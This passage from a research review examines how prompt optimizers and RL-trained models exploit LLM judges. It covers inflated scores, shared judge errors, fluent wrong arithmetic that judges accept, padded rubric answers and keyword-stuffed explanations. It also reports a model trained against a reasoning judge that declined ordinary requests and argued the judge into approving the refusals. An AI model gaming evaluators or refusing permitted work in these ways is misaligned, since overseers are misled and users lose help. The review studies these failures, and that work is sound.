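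One published essay, about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team, originally ended with a light remark that the team finished in the top three. In response to feedback from the judge that the reflection should be deeper, the author model added two sentences about the importance of inspiring people instead of coercing them. The essay had already made that point a few lines earlier, but the judge raised its depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author model returned the same text, and the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7, which suggests that these scores are noisy.

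Pan and colleagues also looked for the conditions that widened the gap by varying whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds of the exchange.

- When the judge and the author saw the same history, the judge's scores pulled away from the human ones, and three shared rounds made the gap larger than one.
- When the two saw different amounts of history, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more information than in the one-round case.
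- A separate copy of the judge, which scored each essay on its own without any history, stayed close to the human scores throughout.

The last result suggests that GPT-3.5 was not simply a bad judge of essays, since its scores went wrong when it could see the conversation. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model, reading the same conversation, come to misread the rubric in the same way.

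This loop revised one essay at a time and produced no lasting prompt. It kept every rewrite regardless of the judge's score, so the judge influenced the essays only through its comments. The experiment is therefore loosely related to prompt optimization, and is closest to systems like GEPA that pass a judge's written criticism to the model doing the rewriting.

Most prompt optimizers have the judge score each answer without any history, the condition Pan and colleagues found safe. Alazraki and colleagues' judge also saw no history, but its scores still diverged from human ratings. Hiding the history may remove one cause of inflated scores, but a prompt writer that learns from thousands of ratings has other ways to find what the judge scores highly.

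### Videos and images

People and judges have agreed much better about video. *VISTA* (Do, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that turns a short request, such as a spaceship entering hyperdrive, into a detailed prompt for a video generator. The system drafts several prompts, makes videos from them, and has a Gemini model compare the videos in pairs until one is left. Other judges criticize the winner's picture, sound and content, and a model revises the prompt to address the criticism. The system repeats this for five rounds of about 30 videos each.

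Five people with experience in prompt optimization compared VISTA's final videos with those from the strongest rival method for 50 requests. They had to pick a winner each time and chose VISTA's video in 66.4% of comparisons. The Gemini judge could also declare a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, VISTA's win rate with the judge was about 63% across the same two matchups, lower than with the human raters.

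Three experts also rated the videos against those made directly from the user's request, on a scale from 1 to 5. Visual quality rose from 3.36 to 3.77 and audio quality from 3.21 to 3.47.

The better prompts account for only part of VISTA's advantage, because VISTA also returns the best video from many attempts. The rival method had the same number of attempts for half of the 50 requests, but not for the other half, which asked for several scenes.

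*VisualPrompter* (2025) describes a system that revises prompts for image generators using feedback on the images. Ten annotators generally preferred the images from the revised prompts, both for how well they matched the request and for how they looked. With the stronger of two image generators, the advantage in looks was slight.

*Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human preference. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model to prepare video prompts about real people, places and processes, using a judge's scores for each step. Human raters gave its videos an overall preference rate of 82.33%. But this model also searches the web and passes reference pictures to the video generator. Having a model only rewrite the prompt raised the overall score on their benchmark from 32.8 to 35.4 out of 100, while the full system reached 70.7. Most of the gain evidently came from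 the facts and pictures.

Video requests may leave more room for real improvement. A one-line request leaves out the camera angle, the sound and the order of events, and a prompt can supply them. An MT-Bench math problem is already complete, so a prompt can add little except a way of presenting the answer. Ordinary viewers can also rate pictures and sound quickly, while a wrong step in a neatly presented calculation is easy to miss.

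### Other human checks on text

For text, the closest thing to a positive result is the small study in which ten students mostly agreed with PDO's judge, but the study included no answers from an unoptimized prompt.

Human raters sometimes review only the prompts, not the answers. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers at their own company to rate optimized prompts for readability, clear specification and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. A model judge gave nearly the same averages (3.77 and 2.77), although the human raters agreed poorly with one another. Readable prompts are easier to maintain, but readability doesn't indicate how good the answers are, since the gibberish prompts raised Llama's scores.

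*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a larger comparison of text outputs, though it trains the model instead of optimizing the prompt. Four model judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's and preferred the trained model's in 56.7 to 62.0% of pairs. The majority verdict of human raters, who did not know which model wrote each answer, favored the trained model in 50.7% of pairs and the original in 8.7%. The remaining 40% or so were ties, compared with 23% for the model judges' majority verdict.

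So the people, like the judges, preferred the trained model, and when they had a preference, they favored it just as strongly. But they more often rated two answers as equally good. These raters were not experts, and the paper treats the test as a rough check. If the pattern holds for prompt searches, though, a judge's win rate would overstate how often readers notice an improvement, even when the improvement is real.

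## Prompts optimized for one judge and scored by another

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers more often check an optimized prompt by having a different judge score its answers. In their study of Swiss law exams, Elganayni and colleagues optimized prompts separately under two judges, then had each judge score the prompts the other had selected.

One judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that tends to mark generously. The other was DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model that marks more strictly. Both judges used the same instructions and the same reference answers, written by the law professors. The four task models were Qwen3-32B, the larger Qwen3-235B, and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Each task model also optimized its own prompts in the adapted ProTeGi search.

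The final test used 2,541 questions not used in the search. Every optimized prompt beat the seed prompt, by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100 when the judge from the search did the scoring. The table shows the gains over the seed prompt for all combinations.

| Task model | Strict judge scores, prompt tuned to strict | Strict judge scores, prompt tuned to lenient | Lenient judge scores, prompt tuned to strict | Lenient judge scores, prompt tuned to lenient |
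|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +2.31 | +5.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +1.00 | +4.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +3.21 | +6.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +5.77 | +6.74 |
| Average | +4.22 | +6.66 | +3.07 | +5.73 |

All eight transferred prompts kept a gain under the other judge, though the smallest (+1.00) is less than two standard errors from zero. For every task model, prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned to the strict judge gained under the lenient one. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that a strict judge's feedback makes the search overfit to that judge, and they advise optimizing with a lenient one.

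Their comparison sets gains on one judge's scale against gains on another's, and the same improvement seems to earn different numbers of points on each. The most striking pair is +12.06 against +5.77, for Qwen3-235B. On answers from the same two prompts, the strict judge puts the lenient-tuned prompt about 6 points ahead of the strict-tuned one, while the lenient judge puts it 1 point ahead. Scores in *LEXAM* (2025), which introduced the exam questions, suggest a reason. Both judges graded answers from 36 models, and Qwen3-32B gave GPT-5's answers about 1 point more than DeepSeek-V3 did but gave gpt-oss-20b's weaker answers 12 points more. A judge that is generous mainly to weak answers has less room to raise their scores when they improve.

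With the scoring judge held fixed, the lenient-tuned prompt still scores higher in seven of eight comparisons. It beats the strict-tuned prompt even under the strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, for three of the four task models. Overfitting to the judge does not easily explain this, because a prompt adapted to DeepSeek-V3's peculiarities should at least score well with DeepSeek-V3. The searches under that judge seem instead to have been poor ones that missed prompts it would have scored higher.

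Each search ran only once, so it is hard to tell how much of this is luck. The standard errors of about half a point cover only the choice of test questions. If neither judge were better to optimize against, a given judge would still produce the better prompt for at least three of the four task models about 31% of the time, and one or the other would do so about 62% of the time. The differences are large enough to make chance less likely than that, but there is only one lenient judge and one strict judge, and they also differ in size, maker and probably much else. The advice to use a lenient judge is therefore only a reasonable hypothesis.

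### What each judge left in the prompts

Elganayni and colleagues report that, of the two judges, DeepSeek-V3 mostly penalized answers for including something they shouldn't have, while Qwen3-32B mostly penalized them for leaving something out. The optimizer turned these criticisms into instructions.

Optimizing against the strict judge turned the prompt for Qwen3-32B into a list of prohibitions, such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements" and a rule against procedural tangents. The judge was instructed to penalize material that was not in the reference answer unless it was certain that the material was correct and relevant. This instruction may have encouraged the prohibitions, since a strict judge would apply it often.

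The optimizer also put fragments of particular exam questions into the same prompt. The prompt instructs the model to treat certain tax rules as "unambiguous tax anchors" for general partnerships, and it distinguishes one statute from something called "Zwerg", German for "dwarf". Elganayni and colleagues describe such terms as fictional legalese. Their main example, a framework of current state, goal definition and "Normkonzept" (norm concept), is probably real, since it resembles the method for drafting legislation, and a course on that subject is among the 60 that supplied questions for the search. The optimizer seems to have taken a real method from one course and prescribed it for all of them.

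The strict-tuned prompt for Qwen3-235B contains a legal error. It warns the model not to stray into other offenses when a case points to "defamation under Art. 303 StGB". Article 303 of the Swiss criminal code covers false accusation, and defamation is in articles 173 and 174. A law student would probably notice the error, but the prompt still scored 6 points above the seed.

The prompts optimized for the lenient judge read more like study guides. The one for gpt-oss-120b is in German and lays out six parts: overview, key questions, legal basis, theoretical background, analysis and conclusion. A "Flexibilitätsregel" (flexibility rule) lets the model leave out parts it doesn't need. The one for gpt-oss-20b has the model classify a question as Swiss law, a comparison between legal systems, or history and philosophy, and then choose a matching structure. For comparative and philosophical questions,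 it lets the model "omit Swiss legal citations".

That permission looks like a real improvement, because the seed prompt's demand for exact Swiss citations does not help with the roughly 37% of test questions that come from international courses or from general ones such as legal history. If the permission explained most of the gains, the gains should be largest on those questions, but Elganayni and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly across areas of law and jurisdictions.

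Their contrast between the two kinds of prompt is also less clear than it sounds. The strict-tuned prompt for gpt-oss-120b has no narrow case rules. It sorts questions by type and asks for issue, legal framework, analysis and conclusion, much as the lenient-tuned prompts do. The lenient-tuned prompt for Qwen3-32B mentions notarial duties and the combination of copyright with data protection, which seem to come from individual questions.

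Narrow rules also do not predict poor transfer. Elganayni and colleagues give two strict-tuned prompts as examples of memorization. The one with the misnumbered article kept 97% of its gain under the lenient judge, while the one with the partnerships and the dwarf kept 36%.

The lenient-tuned prompt for gpt-oss-20b includes the instruction "Write in German", whereas the seed prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question. In the test set, 17% of the questions are in English. If the model obeyed, students who asked those questions got answers in German, which would be useless to anyone who can't read it. Both judges could have overlooked this problem, since they scored the prompt well above the seed, and Elganayni and colleagues report that gains held in both languages.

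### Whether Qwen3-32B favored its own answers

In one of the eight searches, Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the answers, so self-preference should have been most likely there. But the gain was 4.20 points, the smallest that this judge gave to any model whose prompt it had selected, and 3.50 points of it remained when DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The larger Qwen model gained nearly twice as much from DeepSeek-V3 as from Qwen3-32B.

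The data show no family bonus, but the study was not designed to find one. A fixed bonus would raise scores equally before and after optimization, so it would not appear in the gain. Qwen3-32B also gained least under DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that it is worse at improving its own prompts. That weakness could hide a small bonus.

*LEXAM*, the benchmark paper, reports that Qwen3-32B favors its own answers and those of its family, because it scored them higher than the other two judges did. This is weaker evidence of self-preference than it appears, because Qwen3-32B gave the highest of the three scores to 31 of the 36 models, including most of those from other companies. Its scores were 12 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's both for its own answers and for gpt-oss-20b's. Ordinary leniency toward weaker answers explains both gaps.

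### What a second judge can confirm

A judge's error can be split into a part that the second judge shares and a part that is its own. When a prompt replaces the seed, the two gains are then:

gain under judge 1 = change in quality + change in shared error + change in judge 1's own error

gain under judge 2 = change in quality + change in shared error + change in judge 2's own error

A search under judge 1 favors prompts that raise any of the three terms in the first line. It has no particular tendency to raise judge 2's own error, so the second gain is roughly quality plus shared error. If a gain transfers to judge 2, the prompt did not win only by exploiting judge 1's quirks, but its answers may be better or may just have more of a trait both judges overrate. Shared error can be large. In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, three outside judges confirmed at least half of a gain that people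 did not notice. Wu and colleagues and Lumer and colleagues checked their own gains by rescoring with other companies' models, and the same limit applies to those checks.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much error judges share. The study tested nine models from seven companies, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, while unanimous independent judges would almost never have been wrong.

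Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. When φ is 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes and two judges to 1.4, so the second judge adds less than half a vote. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

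*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on a task closer to prompt comparison, choosing the better of two answers. Ten open judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, or 2.9 on a safety dataset. Changing the model family, the style of the judge's prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. In one example, the judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. Counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.03), but counting each pair once did not (z = 1.52). Counting ten judges' votes separately could likewise overstate the evidence that an optimized prompt is better.

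Running one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model, which by Kohli's formula makes nine votes equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. Judges from different model families were still not independent when they shared a prompt, as the two law-exam judges did. Stronger judges were less biased in these tests, but they were still biased.

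These correlations can't be used directly to discount transferred gains, because they include errors that stay the same under every prompt. The errors that matter are those a prompt can increase, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik found in four of five judges. Nobody has measured how strongly Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 share such errors on legal answers. Preferences for length and a fixed exam structure are the obvious candidates, because all ten improved answers that Elganayni and colleagues inspected were longer.

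The reference answers make the study's results more credible. The judges' instructions tie the score to the professor's solution, so an answer covering two of four points should get about half marks. A judge following them has less room to apply its own preferences than one rating helpfulness from 1 to 10, and a longer answer may score higher because it covers more of the points. I think a good part of the gain is probably real, particularly where the seed prompt was a bad fit, but its size is less certain.

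### The missing lawyers

No lawyer rated the optimized answers. Lawyers did rate answers when the benchmark was built, but their ratings offer little reassurance about these two judges. Three Swiss-trained lawyers, each with a doctorate finished or in progress, scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. *LEXAM* then tested whether a model's scores came closer to the average of two lawyers' scores than the third lawyer's did. DeepSeek-V3 came closer in 57% of these comparisons and Qwen3-32B in 53%, and neither passed the test. Giving every answer a 3 would have come closer in 51%.

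That test is harsher than a prompt search requires, since a uniformly generous judge would do badly on it but still rank prompts correctly. The researchers reported how well four other judges' scores tracked the lawyers' (correlations of 0.72 to 0.84 on the German answers), but not how well these two judges' scores did. The lawyers also graded answers written under the original task prompt, so even a good result would not have shown how the judges score the longer, more structured answers that the search produced.

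It would be practical to have lawyers grade the new answers. Each of the three spent about ten hours on the 50 answers, so grading 50 questions under both the seed prompt and an optimized one would take each lawyer about 20 hours. If the change in score varied between questions by about 3 points on the 10-point scale, which is a guess, the average change would be uncertain by roughly 0.8 points either way. That could confirm a gain as large as Qwen3-235B's, which would be 1.2 points on this scale, but most of the other gains would be too small to detect. The benchmark also includes 1,660 multiple-choice questions with known answers, which Elganayni and colleagues left out of their study and which would provide a cheaper but cruder check.

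### Optimizing against several judges at once

A search could use several judges from the start to reduce the influence of one judge's quirks. Elganayni and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B as the task model. They gave each answer the lowest score it received from any judge on the panel. The benchmark's creators had adopted this rule because it came closer to the lawyers' scores than the individual judges on the panel did.

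The panel's score rose by only 0.79 points, from 45.15 to 45.94, which is within the noise. When the judges scored the new prompt separately, it gained 0.99 points with Qwen3-32B and lost 0.78 with DeepSeek-V3. Optimizing against either judge alone had worked better, and the prompt optimized against Qwen3-32B did better even when DeepSeek-V3 scored it.

Elganayni and colleagues blame conflicting feedback, since one judge's feedback called for less in the answers and the other's called for more. Using the lowest score as the panel's score probably made this worse. If one judge gives an answer 0.4 and another gives it 0.7, an edit that raises the second score to 0.9 leaves the panel's score at 0.4. The panel's starting score suggests that this happened often. If DeepSeek-V3 had always been the harshest judge, the panel's average would have equaled DeepSeek-V3's own, 55.8. It was more than ten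 points lower, so the judges must often have disagreed about which answers were poor.

A rule that makes scores more accurate can thus make a search less effective. Averaging the judges' scores would have given the optimizer credit for every improvement, but it would also have let a high score from one judge outweigh a low score from another. The experiment is too small to settle which rule is better, since it was a single run on the task model that gained least from every judge. The judges that separately scored the resulting prompt were also on the panel that selected it, and no outside model or lawyer rated its answers.

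## What changes when the feedback changes

A judge can steer an optimizer such as GEPA through both its detailed feedback and the score used to select prompts. Lumer and colleagues' study of a research agent includes the most direct test of how much the feedback matters.

### A research agent scored on its citations

The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a cited report. It has one prompt for planning and writing and another for searching. GPT-5.4 ran the agent and GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts. Two smaller OpenAI models judged each citation's relevance and factual support, while programs checked the links and the numbering. No source article appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

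GEPA ran the agent 240 times and produced six new versions of the prompts. The winning version raised the average reward on the 24 validation tasks from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 tasks about unseen topics, it raised the reward only from 0.702 to 0.781. It did better than the original prompts on 287 of these tasks and worse on 147.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to luck in picking the winner, since the memorized training answers in the prompt had not helped. They also repeated the search twice with different random seeds. Across the three runs, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123, 0.160 and 0.034, and they argue that memorization would not vary so much. This second argument is weaker, because each run produced a different prompt and one prompt may contain more memorized answers than another.

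A rough calculation supports their explanation. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 between tasks, so an average over 24 tasks is uncertain by about 0.065. The best-scoring of six equally good prompts would then look about 0.08 better than it is. The three runs overstated the gain by 0.106 on average, so luck could account for most of the overstatement. The gain on new topics was positive in every run and averaged 0.107.

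GEPA does not always transfer this well. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports strong gains for GEPA on a first set of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, but weak or negative transfer to tasks added later. Terminal-Bench uses automated tests, so a search can overfit even when no language model is the judge.

### What the search found

The optimizer added a few general rules: the agent should put the answer first, attach each citation to a single claim, check that the page supports that claim, and cite only pages in the collection.

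On 200 of the test tasks, the share of working links rose from 0.827 to 0.913, relevance from 0.804 to 0.898 and factual support from 0.527 to 0.622. The gain in working links makes up a little over a quarter of the improvement in citations, and a judge's bias cannot have inflated it because a program checks the links. The small rescoring by Claude Opus 4.8, another company's model, also showed a gain.

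The rule of one claim per citation is harder to interpret. Suppose a sentence makes two claims and cites a page that supports only one of them. The judge scores that citation 0. If the agent splits the sentence and cites the page twice, the citations score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5, although the research is no better. The reader benefits from seeing which claim the page supports, but perhaps not by as much as the higher score suggests.

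Correct answers hardly became more common. Twelve tasks went from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. In some of those six, the old prompt had led the agent to hedge, and the new one led it to commit to a specific wrong answer.

The prompts also grew with almost every rewrite. The table adds the two prompts together.

| Version | Words | Validation reward |
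|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1,069 | 0.672 |
| 1 | 1,754 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 2,535 | 0.795 |
| 3 | 3,068 | 0.867 |
| 4 (winner) | 3,611 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4,039 | 0.805 |
| 6 | 4,336 | 0.840 |

Versions 5 and 6 were rewrites of version 4, and both scored lower. Lumer and colleagues take this as evidence that bloated prompts do worse. They may be right, but version 4 had the luckiest score of the group, so its rewrites would probably have scored lower even if they were just as good. The drops of 0.069 and 0.034 are also about the size of the noise.

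To see whether the search was necessary, they removed the memorized answers from the winning prompt and kept only the rules. On 100 test tasks, the rules-only prompt scored 0.731, compared with 0.684 for the seed and 0.767 for the full prompt. They conclude that someone could write the rules by hand and get most of the gain. I would be more cautious, because these rules came from the search, and nobody tested what a person would have written without seeing them. Neither the gain from the seed to the rules-only prompt nor the gain from there to the full prompt is statistically significant on its own.

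### Separate scores, comments or a single number

Lumer and colleagues compared four versions of the reward. The standard version gave the optimizer a detailed score for each part of the reward, along with the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. A coarse version allowed only three score levels. A third scored every report three times and averaged the results. The fourth replaced all the separate feedback with one number. They ran the search twice with each version and rescored the resulting prompts on 120 new tasks with the standard judges.

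| Feedback | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Three score levels | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| Single number | +0.040 | −0.021 |

More careful scoring didn't help, although scoring three times made the two runs more alike. Reducing the feedback to a single number was the only change that removed the gain. Lumer and colleagues explain that an optimizer can write a rule when it is told that a cited page doesn't mention the claim, but a score of "0.6" gives it nothing to diagnose.

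That the gain disappeared matters more than the negative sign. One of the two single-number runs apparently kept the seed prompt and so gained nothing. The other must then have lost about 0.04, which is within the noise for 120 tasks, so the safer reading is that the search stopped finding improvements. The experiment removed the separate scores and the written reasons together, so it can't show which of them the optimizer needed.

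Useful comments in this case pointed to specific failures, such as a dead link or an unsupported claim. Comments about taste may be less useful. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a request for depth made a college essay repetitive.

### Copying the feedback into the prompt

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied the feedback on a larger scale, with 1,750 optimization runs on nine tasks. Most of the tasks have known answers, but in one, a judge grades replies to customers against a rubric. The replies must follow eight company policies, such as the refund window, and the seed prompt mentions none of them.

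When the optimizer could read four failed replies with their rubrics, and built each new prompt on the best one so far, the final prompts scored 0.981 on new customer messages. In another version, a model summarized all the failures for the optimizer but left out the rubrics, and the score fell to 0.519. Telling the model to include the rubrics raised the score to 0.869.

The optimizer was therefore learning the rubric. Because this rubric contained the company's actual policies, learning it meant learning how to do the job. If a rubric contained a judge's preferences instead, the optimizer would copy those into the prompt in the same way.

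Feedback that covered more failures made little difference over several rounds. Across the seven main tasks, prompts built on four raw failures per round averaged 0.946, and prompts built on a full summary of all failures averaged 0.928. Once a prompt handles the first four failures, the feedback can show the next four. When each rewrite started again from the seed prompt, scores fell to 0.633 with four failures and 0.789 with the full summary. Yang and Shi built most of these tasks so that the necessary facts appeared only in the feedback, which favors methods that accumulate facts.

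They also found that GEPA's standard instructions tell the rewriting model to copy niche facts about the task into the prompt. Adding a similar sentence to their own optimizer raised accuracy from 37% to 86% at sorting bank customers' queries into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. On a translation task where the prompt already listed every option, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 65% to 59%. If Lumer and colleagues kept GEPA's standard instructions, their winning prompt probably filled up with training answers because the rewriting model treated those answers as facts to copy.

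### Training the model instead of the prompt

Some researchers use a judge's scores to train the model itself with reinforcement learning. This optimizes far harder against the judge's scores than a prompt search does, so it shows what the same incentives produce when the optimizer has more freedom.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school math problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and had to say immediately whether the solution was right. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after 150 training steps, tested on 200 new problems. The judges are Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

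| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| No judge, true answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none of the models became detectably more accurate. Training on the true answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points in a larger test. An even smaller model showed no clear gain from the true answers either, so its lack of improvement with a judge isn't evidence against the judge.

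The larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size also varied widely. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families, one went about a third of the way from its initial error rate to accepting every wrong answer, and another went 85% of the way. The wrong answers they accepted were fluent. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

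### Longer answers under a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies how models exploit a judge that scores answers against a list of specific requirements instead of giving a general verdict. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They tried a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (gpt-oss-120b), and checked both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

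With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly earned rubric items early in training and 65% by the end. The weak judge had typically given credit when an answer met half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required point, or was merely on the right general topic. The strong judge made the same types of mistake about a seventh as often, and its scores stayed close to the panel's.

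Yet the strong judge didn't produce better answers overall. In the medical run, the share of rubric items that the answers satisfied, weighted by importance, rose from 29% to 43%, while the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, they preferred the trained model on 86% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% without it. The table shows their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

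| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a higher rate of error. The rating instructions tie the score to the number of errors (1–2 minor errors for a 5, for example), so a longer answer scores lower even if the same share of its claims is wrong. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this explanation. Answers that satisfied more of the items asking for particular content contained more incorrect claims (r = 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect barely changed (r = −0.01). For a patient, though, three wrong statements in a long answer are worse than one in a short answer.

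Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics themselves are the cause. About 90% of the weight was on items that reward including something, such as a symptom or a disclaimer, and 9% on items that reward avoiding something, such as an incorrect statement. A model can earn most of the points only by adding text. They present this as a correlation and haven't trained a model on a more balanced rubric to test it.

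The research agent's reward instead averaged the scores over all the citations, so an extra paragraph raised the reward only if its citations scored above average. The agent's reports stayed at about 3,200 tokens, though this was measured on only six queries. Whether optimization makes answers longer seems to depend a lot on whether the score adds up points or averages them.

### Judges that reason before scoring

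Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score straight away. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained three other models against these small judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

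On a fixed set of answers, the best judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 88 out of 100 with gpt-oss-120b, and the best judge with reasoning had 89. The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training. Models trained against judges without reasoning reached nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and giving the judge a rubric for each question didn't prevent it. When models were trained against judges with reasoning, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with the judges' own scores.

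In all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected, the Llama model trained against a reasoning judge declined ordinary requests and added text to persuade the judge that declining was correct. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which came from outside the experiment and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

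So the reasoning judges were better only when scored by another judge with the same weakness. This is an extreme case of judges sharing an error, and the design partly caused it, because the small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that material failed in the same way as judges without reasoning.

Judges were also easier to exploit when they wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning than when they wrote about 200. Models trained against judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens got the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b, but those scores include the effect of the trick, so they don't establish that longer reasoning leads to better answers. In Soumik's tests on unoptimized answers, two judges favored longer answers more when asked to reason first.

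### Which of these failures a prompt could produce

A prompt search is protected by how it uses the judge's verdicts rather than by how few it collects. In Wang's reinforcement learning experiments, the judge had gone 30% of the way to accepting every wrong answer after 13 to 49 training steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 graded answers. The search on Swiss law exams graded 960 answers for each prompt it tried in the larger trial. But reinforcement learning uses each verdict to adjust the model, while the law exam search averaged the 960 verdicts into one score and used it to choose between a few prompts.

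A prompt can also produce only behavior that someone can put into words and the task model can carry out. No instruction would reliably get a model to make convincing arithmetic mistakes, so I don't expect Wang's result to carry over in that form. A prompt could tell the model to decline and then justify declining, but anyone who read the prompt or a few answers would notice.

Of all the failures in these training experiments, I would most expect a prompt search to produce longer answers that cover more points. An optimizer could easily write "Cover every relevant aspect", and a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion would favor that instruction.

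Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise way to make such guesses. They trained a small model against judges with known flaws and predicted which flaw it would exploit first. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the model already produced answers that exploited it by how often the judge accepted those answers. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in only 6 of those runs.

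Answers of this kind were so rare in the untrained model (19 out of 174,760) that the researchers had to add examples to its training data before it would exploit any of them. A prompt optimizer can make a rare trait common by adding one sentence to the prompt, so the first number in the product becomes how readily the task model adopts the trait when told to. This is high for length, headings and a confident tone. A user could measure it before starting a search by adding one instruction at a time to the seed prompt and scoring the answers.

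## Reports from optimization loops in commercial use

Companies also run these searches on their own products, and a few have published the results. Most of the evidence comes from Wahi's account, which covers several months of prompt optimization in 2026 on contract analysis, legal compliance review and code review, and catalogs eleven ways the scores went wrong. Other companies' reports are shorter or cover related problems, and none compares a judge's assessment of an automatically optimized prompt with independent evidence as directly.

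Wahi's loops covered ten test suites. Seven are small sets of 9 to 19 contract clauses, and the agent has to decide whether each clause breaks a policy. In two larger suites, of 47 and 100 cases, it has to produce free-form findings or edits to a contract. The tenth involves rating 54 software directories, and for that suite the optimizer rewrote the judge's prompt instead of a task prompt. All the models came from one family, and every pass rate comes from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case, but one case in a suite of nine is 11 percentage points.

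### Explanations with the right words in them

The compliance suites score each answer in three ways. One program compares the agent's yes-or-no decision with a human reviewer's, and another measures how much of the passage the reviewer flagged was quoted by the agent. A model judge then decides whether the agent's explanation means the same as the reviewer's.

In one loop, the optimizer made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. The search found this weakness in the judge without any hint from earlier edits.

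Wahi does not report the number of cases or the precision figures. If the loop ran on a single compliance suite, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13 explanations. No whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the judge must have scored a different number of explanations the second time. A jump that large is unlikely to be chance even with so few cases, but a modest change in precision could easily have gone undetected. In the later theoretical paper, Wahi calls the incident evidence of exploitation, not a controlled estimate.

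The starting score of 23% may also have been less accurate than the later 80%. In another example from these suites, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement but gave different explanations. The judge failed the agent because one standard phrase was missing. If the judge often did this, many of the explanations it first rejected were sound. The gain would still be false, since the agent reasoned no better than before. The score would also have become less useful, because a bad explanation could now pass by using the standard wording.

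### Where the judge went wrong

The judge of code quality made a different mistake. It gave high marks to tidy code with serious faults, as three of its ratings on a 1–5 scale illustrate:

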